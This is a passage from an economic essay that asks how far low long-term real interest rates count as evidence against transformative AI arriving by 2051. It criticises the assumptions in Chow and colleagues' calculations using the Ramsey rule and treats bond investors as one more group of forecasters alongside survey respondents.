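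A low real rate is not enough to distinguish the strong form of the forecast from the moderate form. A 5% chance of transformative AI within 25 years would add about 0.2 percentage points to the 25-year real rate, and a 50% chance would add at most 2.8 points. The difference between a 5% chance and a 30% chance would be about 1.2 points, which is hard to detect in a rate that rose by two points in 2022 for reasons that probably had nothing to do with AI.

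Chow and colleagues also assume in their calculations that transformative AI would cause either extinction or growth of 30% a year, but it might cause neither. If it doubled growth from 2% to 4% a year, the real rate would rise under the Ramsey rule by two percentage points with *σ* at 1, and by about one point with *σ* at 0.53. If growth didn't speed up until the late 2030s, the effect on a 25-year bond would be about half as large.

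Even if bond prices measured investors' expectations perfectly, investors would be only one more group of forecasters, alongside those in the surveys. Like the superforecasters, they may have underestimated AI. The 1.6% rate dates from a month after the release of ChatGPT, when few people had seen what large language models could do. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2051 at 40% on other grounds has some reason to lower that figure because of the bond market, but very little reason to lower it to 5%.
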